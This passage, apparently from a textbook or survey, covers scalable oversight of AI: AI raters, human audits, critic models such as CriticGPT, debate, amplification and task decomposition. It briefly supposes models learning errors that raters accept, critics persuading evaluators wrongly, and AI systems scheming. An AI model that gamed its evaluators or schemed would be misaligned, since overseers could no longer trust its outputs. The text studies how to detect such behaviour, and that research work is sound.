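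With assistance, people corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors. When they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation, the accuracy of their majority answer barely changed across all questions, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with it. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The answers were in random order, and people couldn't see which one Sonnet preferred. Even so, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another answer on the list was right, they seldom picked the right one. The researchers didn't establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall.

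### Errors that the AI rater is confident about

The main objection to routing is that people never see the cases where the AI rater is confident and wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them with confidence above the threshold. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been only 93.5%. Raising the threshold would send more of the errors to people, but also many more correct verdicts, which they might wrongly overturn.

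A more capable AI rater doesn't necessarily reduce the share of errors that routing misses. Li and colleagues found that, when comparing answers, JEV made 12–21% of its errors with a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25–41% for GPT-6. JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. On deception tasks, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, so a confidence threshold would choose cases for review almost at random.

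Training could make the problem worse, because a model may learn to produce errors that the AI rater confidently accepts, and those errors would never reach a human evaluator. The routing experiments used fixed sets of questions, so they don't measure this effect.

The developer can audit a random sample of the AI rater's confident verdicts. About 7.6% of the confident verdicts in the fact-checking experiment were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain seven or eight errors on average and would almost certainly reveal a problem. But correcting those errors would leave more than 90% of the confident errors uncorrected. An audit mainly measures how often the AI rater is wrong, which helps the developer decide whether to change the threshold or stop using the AI rater for a task.

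Rare errors are harder to detect. If one confident verdict in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 will contain no errors 74% of the time. A developer who finds no errors in 300 verdicts can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 errors in a million verdicts. A developer who is worried about one kind of output, such as advice on drug doses, can sample it separately so the audit includes enough examples.

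An audit's results also depend on the auditors' accuracy. Suppose 76 of an AI rater's 1,000 confident verdicts are wrong, and auditors reject 60% of the wrong ones but also 10% of the right ones. They will reject about 138 verdicts, of which about 92 are correct. The developer can adjust for this if she has measured the auditors' error rates against gold labels on similar cases. Otherwise, she may replace a good AI rater because of the auditors' mistakes.

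Auditing a larger sample doesn't help if the auditors and the AI rater share a false belief, so the auditors need an advantage over ordinary evaluators. They should also judge each case before seeing the AI rater's verdict, because seeing it first could make them rely on it too much.

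## Giving evaluators critiques written by a model

Routing sends people the outputs that an AI rater is unsure about, but it doesn't make those outputs easier to judge. Developers can help evaluators by giving them critiques, which point out flaws in an output. One model writes an answer, a critic model writes a critique of it, and the evaluator reads both before judging the answer. The critic is often the same model that wrote the answer, with different instructions or training.

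### Why a flaw can be easier to check than an answer

Suppose one of the 50 claims in the literature review is that a drug reduced deaths by 30% in a trial. To check it, the evaluator has to find the trial and work out which of its figures the claim refers to, which could take ten minutes. A critique could quote the sentence in the trial's abstract that reports a 30% reduction in hospital admissions and the next sentence, which reports no significant change in deaths. She could confirm both quotations in about two minutes without training in the field.

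A critique can also name a large study that the review left out. The evaluator can then confirm that the study exists and contradicts the review.

If the evaluator checks six claims at random, she finds 0.6 of the five false claims on average. Now suppose a critic objects to each false claim with a probability of 60%, and also objects to five true claims. She then has eight objections to check on average, which takes 24 minutes at three minutes each. If she judges them all correctly, she finds three of the false claims on average.

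One confirmed flaw is enough to reject a claim, but the lack of a critique doesn't show that an answer is right. If half of all answers are wrong, and the critic finds a flaw in 60% of the wrong ones and never invents one, about 29% of the answers it doesn't criticise are wrong.

Some critiques are as hard to judge as the answer itself. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a plan to solve climate change. Checking it may raise complex economic questions, which depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

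### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested critiques on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained a language model to imitate human-written summaries and critiques. They then asked evaluators to list as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some evaluators worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt or edit.

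With critiques written by a model, evaluators listed about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But the results would show the same pattern if evaluators had accepted invalid critiques.

The researchers therefore also used summaries in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. They also listed more flaws with critiques, and the people who had written the summaries judged about the same share of them valid (71% with critiques, 73% without).

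This is good evidence that critiques can direct attention to real errors, though evaluators still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The task was fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, so the result doesn't show how much critiques help someone who lacks the necessary expertise.

The researchers also tested whether the model could recognise flaws that it didn't state. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers the model had given to the same question. One used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The other used its critiques, after people had judged whether they were valid and how serious the flaws were. For summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. Among simpler tasks, logic problems showed a similar gap, but critiques led to better choices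 for addition and reading comprehension.

The gap suggests that a model may have useful knowledge that its critiques leave out. But Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could also predict flaws from a writing style that often accompanies them, without knowing what is wrong in a particular summary.

### CriticGPT and bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. This training requires people to rate critiques, which is difficult if they don't know whether the code contains a bug. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, so they knew at least one real problem that a good critique should mention.

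CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. ChatGPT, which lacked CriticGPT's special training, also caught many more than the contractors did. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The 63% figure is a better guide to ordinary errors, though it covers only bugs that a person had already noticed.

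CriticGPT and ChatGPT both invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. In human-model teams, contractors started with a form already filled in with CriticGPT's critique. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, so people helped mainly by removing false alarms. Other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60% of the time, no better than the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

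The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that an evaluator had rated "flawless". Most of them contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read the critique judged in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second evaluator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some people may also have believed a problem that CriticGPT invented. Still, the result suggests that critics can help developers choose which judgements to review.

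Most of these experiments measured the quality of critiques, not the accuracy of the verdicts people reached with them. McAleese and colleagues tested verdicts directly by giving contractors 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard programming problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help them.

The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique for each solution. RLHF creates a similar imbalance because training favours whichever wrong outputs evaluators accept. A developer may therefore need to use more computation on critiques as training continues.

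### When a critic improves a judge's verdicts

A critique gives a judge more to read, so researchers need to check that any benefit comes from the criticism and not just from the extra argument. They can do this by comparing critiques with consultancy, in which a model argues for one answer and nobody argues against it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made this comparison with AI models as judges. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. In the consultancy condition, a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, a critic also stated whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view, and both sides could respond before the verdict. The same model wrote the answer and acted as critic.

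The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from examples and produce exactly the right grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic's advantage couldn't come from evidence the judge lacked.

The study scored judges with macro-F1. For correct answers, let $P$ be the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right and $R$ the share of correct answers that it accepts. Their combined score is

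$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for correct answers and the F1 score for incorrect answers. If 75% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43 out of 100, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked the answer (consultancy → debate) |
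|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant but the last two are not, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3–5 points. In the three successful pairings, the false positive rate fell by 7.3–10 points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before.

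Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for critiques to help. First, the critic has to tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge does when it sees only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had practically no advantage. Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of trusting them. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges did this much less often once they had a critic's argument to summarise.

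The critic's usefulness depended on whether it could check answers better than the judge could. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that difference doesn't explain why the critic didn't help in two of them.

The evidence for the two conditions is limited to five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone. A further test supports the first condition. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that had written the answers and critiques reduced the gain from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The critic's arguments were the same, but the new judge was much better at judging answers without them. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also reduced the gain, to 7.3 points, so part of the original benefit came from instructions that had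 made the judge worse in the consultancy condition.

The researchers also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the answer and the critic's opening statement, and found no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time with and without rebuttals. A developer who needs verdicts on tasks like these can therefore ask for one critique instead of a longer exchange. The study didn't train any models on the verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

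In the successful pairings, judges with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. A developer would keep a separate judge because the critic might be unreliable or try to mislead, but the experiment didn't include a critic with a reason to mislead.

No people served as judges in these experiments. A person may check a critic's claims less thoroughly than a model that can work through a program line by line, or may notice a mistake that related models all miss. Results with people are less encouraging so far. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall advantage from the simple forms of help it tested.

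### How critiques can mislead

A critique that describes a nonexistent flaw can lead an evaluator to change a correct verdict to a wrong one. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems that CriticGPT had invented. This form of over-reliance is most likely when the evaluator can't check the critique herself.

Critics also exaggerate trivial flaws. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also accept files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT correctly identified this security hole, but it also criticized the program for a minor limitation, that it could open files only for reading. An evaluator who counts criticisms may underrate an answer with several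 trivial flaws and overrate one with a single serious error.

A critic trained on evaluators' approval, like any model trained by RLHF, may learn to persuade evaluators even when its critiques are wrong. The bugs inserted for CriticGPT's training reduced this risk by giving evaluators a known error to look for. But before the researchers added a search for longer critiques, training on these bugs had also biased CriticGPT towards leaving out many kinds of error that were rare among them.

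Flaws that the critic shares with the author are harder to detect because the critique doesn't mention them. The critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues erred mostly by approving wrong answers rather than by inventing objections to correct ones. Shared blind spots between author and critic would explain this, but it could also mean that some errors are hard for any model to find.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) provides similar indirect evidence from OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as Codex, the company's code-writing system. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. Programmers also changed their code after 46% of its comments on Codex's code, compared with 53% on human code. The bugs in Codex's code may have been harder to find, and the researchers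 consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But the test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not reveal errors that both the reviewer and the people had missed. A critic model from another company might find some of these, although models from different companies also share many errors.

### Choosing how much the critic should report

A critic that reports more problems usually finds more real flaws but also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance without retraining CriticGPT. For each program, they generated 28 possible critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

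$$R(c)+\lambda\,n(c)$$

where $R(c)$ is the reward model's score for critique $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of passages it comments on, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each passage. A larger $\lambda$ leads to longer critiques that miss fewer bugs but contain more invented ones. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have meant repeating the whole RLHF process.

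Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether a single comment is worth showing. Let $p$ be the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ the cost that a correct comment saves, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the extra cost of a false alarm. The expected benefit is

$$pS-V-(1-p)F$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose a comment on the literature review takes three minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another five. If catching a serious error saves 30 minutes of later work, the comment is worth showing when it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If catching a trivial error saves only five minutes, the chance must be at least 80%. The developer can therefore allow more false alarms about serious flaws and penalise trivial complaints heavily.

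The best balance between missed errors and false alarms also depends on who uses the critique. Trębacz and colleagues accepted more false alarms from automatic checks during training, where missing an error is worse. For reviews shown to programmers, they accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since people tend to ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. Both kinds of mistake matter when an evaluator provides training data, because a missed error can affect the model and false alarms take up her limited time.

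Giving the critic better access to evidence can reduce both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could examine all of a project's code and run programs than when it saw only the proposed change. For the literature review, the critic would need the full text of the cited papers. Each comment should quote the disputed claim and the passage that contradicts it, so the evaluator can check the evidence without relying on the critic's interpretation.

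The critic should make few enough comments that the evaluator has time to look for flaws it missed. If eight comments take 24 minutes of an hour-long review, she can spend ten minutes on each of three claims that the critic didn't mention. She should choose these claims at random so that the developer can combine the results from many reviews to estimate how many errors the critic misses.

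## Breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check

A critique helps an evaluator find flaws, but she still has to reach a verdict on the whole output. A developer can instead divide the judgement into smaller questions, have people or models answer them, and combine the answers. Each question may take only a few minutes to answer, even when nobody could judge the whole output at once. The approach fails if people make mistakes on too many parts, or if a flaw lies in how the parts fit together.

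### Building up from easier questions

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions and gives them to copies of the model in training. She combines their answers into an answer to the original question, and the model learns to give that combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model can then handle harder subquestions, so the person can answer harder questions with their help.

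Suppose a table sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number in that range, and a model must find where 5 ends up after 64 steps. If the model can follow one step, two copies can follow two, with the second starting where the first stopped. Once the model has learned to follow two steps by itself, two copies can follow four. Six rounds of this doubling reach 64 steps, and nobody needs to know the right answer in advance.

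Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks of this kind, including finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice the computation. The method needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed program did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split realistic questions well, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

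*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes recursive reward modelling, which divides up the evaluation instead of the task. The developer trains a first model on tasks that people can judge unaided. That model helps people judge a second model's work on harder tasks, the second model helps them judge a third, and so on. In the literature-review example, the newest model would write the whole review, while earlier models would look up the cited passages and search for missing studies for the evaluator. Her judgements would then train the reward model.

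In iterated amplification, the model learns to reproduce an answer that a person assembled, while in recursive reward modelling it can find its own way of doing the task, and the person only has to recognise a good result. This freedom also allows the model to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. *AI Alignment* explains that each level also relies on feedback from the level below, so later models may learn to make a kind of error that the first model never detects. The two methods could end up quite similar, since Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important uses of amplification would also train the model on a reward.

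### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied these ideas to a realistic task, summarising whole books. The model, from the GPT-3 family, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and repeated this until one summary remained. Books with hundreds of thousands of words needed up to three rounds of combining.

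To train the model, people wrote example summaries and then compared pairs of the model's summaries. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which was either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries, so they could judge a summary of half a novel without reading the novel. Judgements from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much each.

The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which were not in its training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

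Summaries of whole books also got much lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because errors at every level carried through to the final result. An evaluator who saw only lower-level summaries could not tell if one of them was false. More training at the higher levels didn't solve the problem, since a model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on all levels. This may be because each round of training changed the lower-level summaries, so the model had to combine summaries unlike those it had trained on.

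Some of the errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning a dance. The model saw only that passage and described a marriage proposal. In a mystery, an early detail may become important several chapters after the summary has dropped it. A growing resentment between two characters may show only in details too small to appear in any chapter summary. Even when the events were right, the summaries often read like lists instead of a coherent story.

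The method did make errors easier to trace. A reader who doubted a statement in the final summary could follow it through the lower-level summaries to the original passage. Iterated amplification doesn't allow this, because the trained model answers directly and may not use the person's way of splitting the question.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a team of evaluators checks all 50 claims in the literature review, and each verdict is right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 50 verdicts are right is

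$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

For a 95% chance, they would need to be right 99.9% of the time on each claim.

With three independent evaluators per claim, the majority verdict is right with probability $0.98^3+3\times0.98^2\times0.02\approx 0.9988$, and all 50 verdicts are right about 94% of the time. But the team must make 150 checks, which takes 25 hours at ten minutes each. If the three evaluators always make the same mistakes, the chance that all 50 verdicts are right stays at 36%.

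The developer can save much of this work by choosing a better rule for combining the verdicts. The table assumes independent errors and 98% accuracy on both true and false claims:

| Rule | Accepts a flawless review | Accepts a review with one false claim | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the review if an evaluator rejects any claim | 36% | 0.7% | 50 |
| Allow one rejected claim | 74% | 38% | 50 |
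| Have a second evaluator confirm each rejection | 98% | 4% | 51–52 on average |
| Take a majority of three on every claim | 94% | 0.1% | 150 |

Confirming rejections takes only one or two extra checks and removes most false alarms, but it misses more false claims than a majority vote of three. Debate is another way to reduce the number of parts that people have to judge, because it directs them to the part that the two models dispute.

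### What the parts leave out

Judging the 50 claims correctly won't reveal a study that the review left out. An evaluator who sees one claim at a time also can't tell whether the conclusion goes further than the claims justify.

The research organisation Ought studied factored cognition, in which people solve a problem together although each sees only a small piece of it. In one set of experiments, each judge saw a single step of an argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This may be because a step can look valid or invalid depending on text that the judge cannot see.

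Some parts also remain hard to judge after splitting. Bowkis and colleagues consider an assessment of whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Part of the assessment is deciding how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new system. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say that how often this is true in safety research is an open question.

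People can combine the parts wrongly even if every part is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each offering evidence that a system isn't scheming. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the system is scheming, and each paper's result is three times as likely if it isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to $3^{10}$ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

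Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. After reading them, the reader still thinks there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence about scheming. The probability of scheming is then at least $0.1\times0.5=5\%$, about 3,000 times higher than if the papers were independent, even if no single paper contains a mistake.

The same thing can happen in a literature review when five claims accurately report five papers that all analysed the same group of patients. An evaluator checking one claim at a time will confirm all five, and the person who combines the verdicts may count one body of evidence five times. The form for each claim should therefore have a field for where the data came from, so that the person combining the verdicts can spot the overlap.

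Assessing fewer papers would make such overlaps easier to find. But if an AI system chooses the most important papers, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that the system instead produce a few new pieces of research that capture what the larger collection established. A separate system would try to predict the collection's conclusions from the new pieces alone, and its success would show how much information they preserved. The researchers haven't tested this idea.

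### Using experts who can only rule out answers

Sometimes no expert can answer a question, but several experts can each rule out one possible answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements.

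Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different expert's field. The developer picks one expert at random and asks whether the answer in her field is right. If she says yes, the developer knows the right answer. If she says no, she has ruled out one option, and the developer records whether the model chose that option.

Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $q$ the share of questions on which it avoids the option that the expert ruled out. When the model is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the expert is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The model therefore avoids the excluded option with probability $1-\frac{1}{K-1}$, which gives

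$$q=A+(1-A)\left(1-\frac{1}{K-1}\right)=\frac{A+K-2}{K-1}$$

Solving for the accuracy gives

$$A=(K-1)\,q-(K-2)$$

If there are four options and the model avoids the excluded one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is $3\times0.9-2=70\%$.

An exclusion carries less information than a right answer, so the developer needs more of them. To match the precision of $n$ right answers, she needs

$$n\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

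exclusions. That is about 3.9 times as many with four options and an accuracy of 70%, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

The experiments show the same loss of precision. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 300 exclusions gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy on the full dataset. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the average estimate was 77.0%, close to the full-dataset accuracy of 78.0%, but the standard deviation across three runs was 12.5 points. A weighted average of the estimates from 300 right answers and a larger number of exclusions gave 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Exclusions are therefore most useful as a supplement when a developer can collect some right answers but not enough.

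Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat manually designed ones on three benchmarks, although the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better.

In all of these experiments, the researchers created the exclusions from answers they already knew instead of asking experts, so the results don't show how experts' mistakes would affect the estimate. The formula magnifies such mistakes. If they shift $q$ by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy shifts by three points with four options and by 15 points with 16. The estimate also depends on choosing the expert at random. If experts could choose which option to exclude, they might pick the most obviously wrong one. The model would nearly always avoid that option, so the estimate would be too high.

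The method measures accuracy across many questions, so the developer can't use it to check whether one particular answer is right. It also needs a fixed list of options, though Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. When a product fails, for instance, engineers responsible for different components can each say whether the fault is in theirs.

### Accepting a claim after enough passed checks

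Zhang and colleagues consider how many checks a claim should pass before a person accepts it. In their main example, an AI model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, then picks requirements at random and checks them against the records. She rejects the schedule as soon as one check fails, or if she runs out of time before gathering enough evidence.

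Let $q$ be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly, and let $c$ be a lower limit on the chance that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, her mistakes always let a false claim pass. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

$$\bar q=1-c\,(1-q)$$

Her evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. If she is willing to accept a false claim with probability $\delta$, she accepts when the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for $\delta=5\%$.

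This rule works because evidence for a false claim cannot grow on average. Each check multiplies the evidence by $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$, and otherwise reduces it to zero. Its expected value never exceeds 1, so the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee holds even if the AI model adapts its answers to her questions, as long as the limits on $q$ and $c$ still hold.

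The number of checks needed depends on how likely each one is to expose a false claim. If every check catches a false claim at least half the time and the reviewer makes no mistakes, five checks are enough. But if a schedule has 100 requirements and violates only one, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the violation. With $c=0.9$ and $\delta=5\%$, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. Even a perfect schedule is unlikely to pass that many if her mistakes include marking met requirements as violated.

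Random checks have the same weakness when one of a review's 50 claims may be false. If evaluators are right 98% of the time, the rule requires 152 passed checks, because random draws often repeat claims. If every mistake about a true claim leads to rejection, a flawless review would pass all 152 checks less than 5% of the time. Checking each claim once and then confirming any rejections works far better.

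The rule is more useful when one check can expose an error anywhere in the work. Suppose an AI model multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers). In Freivalds' check, a reviewer multiplies a random column of zeros and ones by the second matrix and then by the first, multiplies the same column by the claimed result, and compares the two answers. A wrong result passes at most half the time, wherever the error is.

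Zhang and colleagues compared five such tests with doing the whole multiplication by hand, giving both the same total effort. The targets were to accept a wrong result at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time. The tests met both targets, at most 3.3% for wrong results and at least 91% for right ones. The full multiplication did better on right results (94%) but missed the target for wrong ones, with an upper limit of 6.2%. These figures depend on assumptions about how often people make mistakes. When the researchers halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it also met both targets.

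The study had no human participants. In its simulations, one AI model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer, but the questioner didn't follow the evidence rule. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of correct first answers and 32% of wrong ones. The fact that an answer survived questioning is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, unless we know how likely the questions were to expose an error.

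### Choosing where to cut

The developer should keep parts that depend on each other together. In the literature review, one evaluator could check all the claims about a given trial, since she needs to read the same paper for each of them. She also needs the text around each claim, the relevant passages from the source and definitions of technical terms. If a claim relies on an earlier one, she should see both. Wu and colleagues gave their model summaries of the preceding parts of the book for the same reason, but the error about the marriage proposal shows that such context isn't always enough.

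Showing evaluators more text leaves them less time to check it, so the developer should test different amounts of text on claims with gold labels. If evaluators often choose "cannot assess" because they lack context, the parts are probably too small.

A further cut is worthwhile only if it makes the combined verdict more accurate. Suppose evaluators judge a part correctly with probability $p$, and could split it into $n$ smaller parts that they would each judge correctly with probability $r$. If their errors are independent and every verdict has to be right, splitting helps when

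$$r^n>p$$

For example, if evaluators are right 85% of the time, splitting the judgement into four pieces helps only if they are right more than 96% of the time on each piece. When measuring $r$, the developer should give evaluators only a quarter of the original time for each piece, or the comparison will unfairly favour splitting. When the remaining question is a matter of judgement, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion, she should stop splitting and ask several experts to answer it and record their reasons.

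Someone also has to judge the output as a whole. For the literature review, one person could search for missing studies without relying on the review's references, and another could compare the conclusion with the evidence. Both should know which claims the evaluators couldn't assess.

The developer can audit the combined verdicts by having experts judge a random sample of complete reviews without seeing the verdicts on the parts. When the experts disagree with a combined verdict, she can check whether an evaluator misjudged a part or whether correct verdicts on the parts were combined wrongly. She can also test the combining step alone by supplying gold labels for every part, because any remaining errors must then come from how people combined them.

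The test set should include reviews that draw incorrect conclusions from claims that are each correct. The developer could remove the largest contrary study from one review, present several analyses of the same patients as independent evidence in another, and overstate the conclusion of a third. If the procedure accepts these reviews, checking individual claims more carefully won't help.

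## Setting up a debate and what the theory promises

Splitting a judgement into parts still leaves people with many of them to check. When two models debate, each gains by finding the weakest point in the other's argument, so the judge may only have to check the one point they end up disagreeing on.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. It has five steps:

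1. Two models, usually called Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who won, for example by choosing the model that made the most useful true statement.
5. The winner's reward equals the loser's penalty.

The developer repeats this many times, with a model playing against a copy of itself. A reward model trained on people's verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, users can ask the model for its answer without running a debate.

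In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now needs to check only how long an expedited passport takes. If she had stopped the debate as soon as she felt sure, she might have chosen Alaska because of an objection that Bob could answer.

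A dispute over much harder material can narrow in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine that Alice writes a large change to a program and Bob reviews it. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob objects to a single step, a call to a library function, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

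The judge sees only one of the possible lines of argument. That line is still good evidence if both debaters are strong, because each would have chosen a better reply if one existed. Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but she can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

For debate to work, a debater must be able to win by refuting a single point, however many other points the opponent has made. Otherwise a liar could protect one false claim by surrounding it with true ones. Judges may find this rule unnatural, especially if the opponent's other points are emotionally convincing.

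### The bet that lies are hard to defend

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep her story consistent with every fact her opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. Suppose the debaters can see a photograph of a cat but the judge can't. Alice points to a small area and says it is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the photograph shows a dog, says the area is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green just above or below that area. Bob now has to lie again, and Alice can eventually reveal a pixel that contradicts him.

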